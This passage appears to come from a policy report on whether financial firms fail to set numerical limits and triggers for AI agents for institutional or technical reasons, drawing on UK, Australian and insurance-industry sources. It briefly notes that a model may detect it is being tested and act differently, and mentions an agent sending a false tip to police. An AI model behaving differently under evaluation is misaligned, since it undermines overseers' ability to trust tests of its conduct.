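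Banking associations have complained about this kind of uncertainty. The Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers said members had struggled with examiners who may not have understood the benefits and risks of particular uses of AI, which could lead to "hesitation, if not risk-aversion" across a whole organisation. A published figure would protect a bank from some disputes with examiners, but the bank would have to accept a number it didn't choose.

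## Whether the gap is institutional or technical

The FSB asks firms for clear triggers. To follow that advice fully, a firm has to choose a figure, justify it, enforce it in software and keep records that prove it was enforced. For its €2,000 trigger, the invoice firm would need the calculation behind the amount, a payment system that holds larger payments and a log of the payments held. Knight Capital had a figure, $2 million, but no software that enforced it.

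There are two broad explanations for why firms don't set useful thresholds. On the institutional view, they could do so now, but nobody has made them responsible for it or given them the information they need. Others see the problem as technical, because nobody can yet measure agents' failures well enough to justify a specific threshold.

### How far firms have got

The most detailed evidence comes from British finance. The Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) draws on a survey answered by 196 firms, 105 of which completed the full version, which asked about agents. *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (Turner, 2026) reports that 80% of the 105 had deployed agents. Agents acted within predefined rules at 46% of the firms and needed a person's approval for certain actions at 22%. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that could start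 and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time.

Of the 105 firms, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring and about half periodic reviews. A firm that doesn't monitor an agent can't know when the agent has reached a stop trigger. Some of the missing monitoring may be harmless. Financial News' *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) reports that firms rated only about 7% of their AI systems as highly important, and a tool that summarises meetings doesn't need constant attention. However, the figures may overstate how many firms carry out these checks, because firms described their own practices and those that completed the long version may be better organised than the rest.

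Other surveys give very different impressions. A June report from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. Most of the difference between 93% and 2% probably comes from the wording, since an agent that works within fixed rules has some autonomy but not "broad autonomy". *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advises scepticism about claims of AI adoption because there is no clear definition.

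Crosman (2026), in *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, reports a Wolters Kluwer study that found 72% of banks lacked kill switches for AI models and a way to report failures. Wolters Kluwer sells compliance software to banks, so it benefits if they feel unprepared.

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) examined a group of large banks, insurers and pension trustees in late 2025. Its *Summary of common weaknesses and expectations for regulated entities* (2026) criticised overreliance on vendors' presentations and too little examination of risks such as unpredictable model behavior. APRA expects boards to oversee "clearly defined triggers" for acting when AI doesn't operate as expected, but it proposed no additional requirements "at this stage". Six months later its chair, John Lonsdale, said that two of its three concerns about AI had worsened,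 according to *Regulator says AI threat has worsened and governance still lags* (Wood, 2026). *AI risk report warns financial services against tick-box governance* (Martin, 2026) describes a study by Australia's Actuaries Institute and the University of Technology Sydney that also found governance lagging in financial services.

These figures cover policies, monitoring and kill switches. A firm could have all three and still have guessed its approval amount, so the share of firms with a justified threshold is unknown and could be well below half.

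### The case that institutions are the obstacle

A firm can cap its losses from an agent without knowing how often the agent fails. When the invoice firm chose its cap of €80,000 an hour, it assumed that every payment was wrong. It needed to know only how much the board would tolerate losing, how much money the firm could recover and how quickly someone could stop the agent, which a drill would measure. If the firm did not know how much it could recover, it could assume it would recover nothing, and the cap would still keep the loss within €100,000 as long as someone stopped the agent within 75 minutes.

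Payment authorities have also set limits without this knowledge. India's NPCI gave agents the same spending limits it had already set for people. Stock exchanges chose their first circuit-breaker levels after a single crash and later revised them. On the institutional view, a firm should likewise start with a cautious limit for its agents and change it as evidence comes in.

The firm first needs someone whose job is to choose the figure. EthicAI, a British company that assesses how organisations govern AI, told the FSB that every class of action an agent can take should have a named owner. At the invoice firm, the accounts department knows the suppliers and the IT department controls the permissions, so each could easily leave it to the other to set a limit on changes to suppliers' bank details.

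EthicAI also called the distance between guidance and its application "fundamentally a skills gap". It says few people can choose the right tests for a particular use of AI and judge whether the evidence is good enough. The company sells this expertise, so it has an interest in making the claim, but a shortage of skilled staff would help to explain why firms have policies but no numerical thresholds. Training and money could reduce the shortage even if measurement methods did not improve.

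A mandate and liability would give firms a reason to spend that money. Neither APRA nor the FSB requires a firm to have a payment trigger, and a lender whose agent wrongly rejects an applicant bears little of the harm. The British rules on disruption are evidence that a mandate can work, because they made banks choose a figure.

#### What developers know and their customers don't

Firms understand the AI they buy much less well than the AI they build. In the UK survey, 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the systems they developed internally, while 24% reported deep knowledge of third-party systems, according to Financial News. For third-party systems, 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. Third parties supplied 53% of the systems that firms considered highly important, up from 35% in 2024.

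As a result, a firm may not learn that a model update has made its measured error rate outdated. GFMA blames an "inherent information asymmetry" between AI providers and the firms that use their products, and wants providers to disclose material changes promptly. It adds that financial firms may lack the bargaining power to get what they need by contract.

JPMorganChase wants policymakers to set expectations for suppliers, including minimum controls and enough information for customers. If one of the world's largest banks wants this help, a wholesaler with one invoice agent is unlikely to negotiate such terms with its supplier on its own.

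Common standards are also scarce. GFMA notes that the big model providers each have their own safety controls and audit logs, so a firm that uses two providers may have to build its monitoring twice.

British authorities can now supervise some suppliers directly. Financial News reports that the Treasury has designated four cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle) and that supervision was due to start in July. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't on the list. The scheme is about the resilience of the providers' services, so it would help if one of them had an outage but wouldn't obviously help a bank find out why its agent had begun to misread invoices.

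### The case that measurement is the obstacle

Even if the invoice firm had had a named owner, a legal duty to set a trigger and full access to its supplier's records, its test would still have put the amount at which review becomes worth its cost anywhere between €700 and €10,000. More tests would narrow that range, but only until the next major update. If a fraudster keeps looking for weaknesses, there may be no stable error rate to measure.

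Full access doesn't guarantee that a company will notice failures, either. Anthropic held all the records of the false tip to the Philadelphia police and still took 72 days to find it.

Rare disasters are harder still. The board might accept a €100,000 loss no more than once in ten years. To show from experience, with 95% confidence, that losses of this size are that rare, the firm would need about 30 years without one, and the supplier will have replaced the model many times by then. A cap limits the size of each loss but not how often losses occur, so the same cap would allow a €100,000 loss every month or once a decade.

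Nor is there an agreed measure of failure, which is why the same test could give the invoice agent three different error rates.

JPMorganChase comes closest to holding this view. It told the FSB that many practices for governing agents "remain nascent", and that some controls depend on suppliers' technology, which is still developing. That claim also suits its argument for flexible guidance. In Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), Sasha Romanosky, who studies cybersecurity and insurance at the research organisation RAND, says the AI industry is still discovering what its systems can do and which controls would contain them. *Agents of Change* (2026), from the trade body techUK, lists human oversight at scale and changes in agents' behavior over time among the unsolved challenges.

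None of them argues that measurement is the whole problem. JPMorganChase also wants more information from suppliers, and techUK proposes an institutional remedy, a workstream of companies and authorities on governing agents. EthicAI and GFMA each name one institutional obstacle but don't deny the technical ones. Nobody named here argues that the gap is purely institutional or purely technical.

### What is missing for each kind of threshold

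The answer depends heavily on which threshold a firm is trying to set.

| Threshold | What the firm has to know | Main obstacle today |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | The tolerable loss and the time needed to stop the agent | Institutional: someone has to choose the limit and build it |
| Approval trigger | The agent's error rate, the reviewers' catch rate and the cost of a review | Mostly institutional: the firm could measure these but often hasn't |
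| Stop trigger | The normal number of errors and how soon they come to light | Mostly technical: many errors stay hidden |
| Release criterion | The acceptable failure rate and whether the tests resemble real work | Both: the firm can choose the rate, but tests may not predict attacks or rare disasters |
| Reporting threshold | Which harms matter and who needs to know | Institutional for the definition, technical for finding the incidents |

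**Hard limits** fit the institutional view best. Some firms have already set one at zero. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. A firm can impose such a ban without knowing how often an agent would fail, though it gives up whatever the agent could have earned. These firms may well have chosen a ban because they can't predict what an AI trader would do, but if so, that uncertainty led them to set a stricter limit rather than none.

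Limits are harder to write when the harm has no unit of measurement or the agent can do almost anything. A firm can cap an agent's payments at €80,000 an hour, but it can't easily cap the damage from an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen.

A firm can do most of the measuring for approval triggers itself. It can estimate its reviewers' catch rate by planting false invoices, which takes some work and a willingness to find out that the reviewers miss fraud. New kinds of fraud remain a technical problem, because planted invoices can only imitate frauds that someone has already thought of.

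A **stop trigger** needs someone with the authority to use it. Management can grant that authority in an afternoon, but noticing the errors takes longer. If the invoice firm finds only half its errors on the day they occur, it will usually miss even a tripled error rate. The problem is worse for a coding agent, whose mistakes may not surface for months. A mandate would make firms set a threshold in these cases, but the threshold might have little effect.

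A firm can set its own **release criteria**, such as accepting a 1% failure rate. It is less able to ensure that its tests predict how the agent will behave after release, especially if the model can detect that it is being tested. This is a modest problem for an ordinary invoice agent, but it accounts for nearly all the difficulty when a developer is trying to rule out a catastrophe.

EU financial rules already include numerical reporting thresholds, so technical obstacles don't prevent legislators from writing them. Wholesalers have no such rule because legislators haven't passed one. GFMA suggests building on FIRE, a common format for incident reports that the FSB published in 2025, but notes that national laws restrict what firms may share across borders. A common format would make reports comparable, but someone would still have to detect the incidents.

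### Whether better measurement leads to better limits

Some American stockbrokers set poor limits despite having good data, which suggests that measurement may not be the main obstacle. Brokers can count every order instantly, have decades of price data, and have been legally required to set limits since 2011. FINRA still finds brokers with thresholds that are unreasonable or that they can't explain. Its examples don't establish how common this is, since it publishes the failures and most brokers may comply.

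The UK survey could support a better test. Firms say they know their own AI far better than the AI they buy. If they lack justified thresholds because they lack knowledge, they should have many more of them for the systems they built. If they have equally few for both kinds of system, the more likely explanation is that nobody asked for them.

Firms also still use agents mostly where measurement matters less. No more than 9% of respondents expected to use them to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, even when Turner includes deployments planned for the coming year. A firm whose agents only draft and search has little reason to calculate a payment trigger, so some figures are missing because firms don't need them yet.

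### What shared incident data could and couldn't settle

On the institutional view, firms could solve much of the measurement problem by pooling their records. If 100 firms like the invoice firm did this for a year, they would have 25 million payments, enough to measure the average error rate almost exactly.

The average error rate across firms might not be much use to any of them. If half the firms had an error rate of 0.1% and half had 1.5%, the pooled rate would be 0.8%, and the approval formula would give every firm a trigger of €1,250. The firms with the lower rate should have used €10,000 and the others about €700. Firms would also need to share the type of invoice, the model and its version, and the checks around it, so that each could compare itself with similar firms.

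Firms would also have to report how many payments their agents made. No one can calculate an error rate from a database of 500 wrong payments without knowing whether the agents made 10,000 payments or 10 million. Most incident reporting schemes collect only the failures.

Pooling helps least with faults that affect every firm at once. Suppose all 100 firms use the same model, the developer updates it 12 times in the year, and no update causes a serious fault. The firms then have 12 observations of this risk, not 25 million. With 95% confidence, they could conclude only that the chance of a serious fault from any given update is no more than about 22%.

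Shared records would be more useful for figures that vary less between firms or that one firm can't learn alone. These might include how long faults run before someone notices, how much money banks recover and which checks would have caught the error. A firm could use the first two directly to set its hourly cap, so shared data would improve hard limits quickly. Stable failure rates would take longer to establish, and for attacks that might never be possible.

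### Whether insurers can price the risk

Insurers have a stronger reason than most to estimate the risk of agents failing, because they lose money if they get it wrong. But Claims Journal reports that there is little historical claims data on losses caused by AI, which makes the risks hard to price. Suppose the invoice firm wanted cover for one loss of €100,000. If the yearly chance of that loss was 1 in 100, the expected claim would be €1,000 a year. If the chance was 1 in 5, the expected claim would be €20,000 a year. An insurer that can't tell which firms have the higher risk has to charge careful firms too much, charge careless ones too little, or refuse both.

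Some insurers are refusing to cover generative AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has produced three generative AI exclusions for general liability insurance. Together they remove cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes libel. If the invoice agent falsely accused a supplier of fraud, the firm's policy might not cover the lawsuit. Jergler (2026) reports in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, has seen more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the exclusions. By November the exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, according to Lucas (2026) in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*.

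Erin Kenneally says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) that insurers are writing AI out of policies faster than they are writing it in. Her company, DLTASKOP, aims to give insurers the evidence to price AI risk and would benefit if they agreed with her. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

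Cyber insurers, by contrast, are mostly clarifying how existing policies apply to AI and have added few exclusions, Claims Journal reports. QBE, for example, says that losses from a conventional cyber incident remain covered if AI played a part. But an agent can cause a loss without any such incident. An invoice agent that pays the wrong account is using permissions the firm gave it, so there may be no hacker or unauthorised access. Some insurers may decide that a costly decision by an agent working as designed isn't a cyber event.

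A few companies sell cover for specific AI risks. Claims Journal names Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL, which cover failures such as a model performing worse than expected or producing false information. Insurers can therefore price some failures, though it will take years of claims to find out whether the prices are right. They can also sell cover based on a rough estimate if they limit the payout, much as the invoice firm limits its losses with a cap.

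An insurer may be able to measure a risk and still exclude it, because many customers could suffer losses at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing €100,000 when an AI agent fails. If the agents fail independently, the insurer pays about 100 claims a year, or €10 million. If they all use one model and fail together, it pays €1 billion about once a century and nothing in other years. The average yearly cost is the same, and the insurer may know it exactly, but a €1 billion year could bankrupt it. Executives told Claims Journal that some insurers are discussing exclusions for this kind of shared failure. More accurate failure rates wouldn't remove the need for these exclusions, but a government backstop or a cap on the insurer's total coverage for any one model might.

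### What would change each side's mind

The institutional view would be weaker if firms got what they were asking for and still couldn't produce useful figures. For instance, a regulator might require payment triggers, suppliers might announce every update, and ten similar firms might test the same agent by the same method. If their error rates then differed tenfold, or jumped after every update, the missing mandate would not have been the main problem. Frequent large losses at firms whose agents had stayed within carefully chosen caps would also count against the view.

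The technical view would be weaker if firms had good measurements and still set no limits. A company with a year of audited payments, a steady error rate and no written trigger would be a clear example, and a few dozen such companies would be hard to reconcile with the view. The view would also be weaker if insurers sold cover for agents' mistakes at prices that matched the claims for several years in a row.

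The British regulators could collect some of this evidence in their next survey. They could question the firms whose agents act within predefined rules, which were about 48 of the 105 this time. Each firm would give the largest action an agent may take without approval, the reason for that limit and when software last enforced it. Firms that couldn't give a reason would have a limit they can't justify. Supervisors would need to visit any firm that answered "not applicable" for an agent that moves money.
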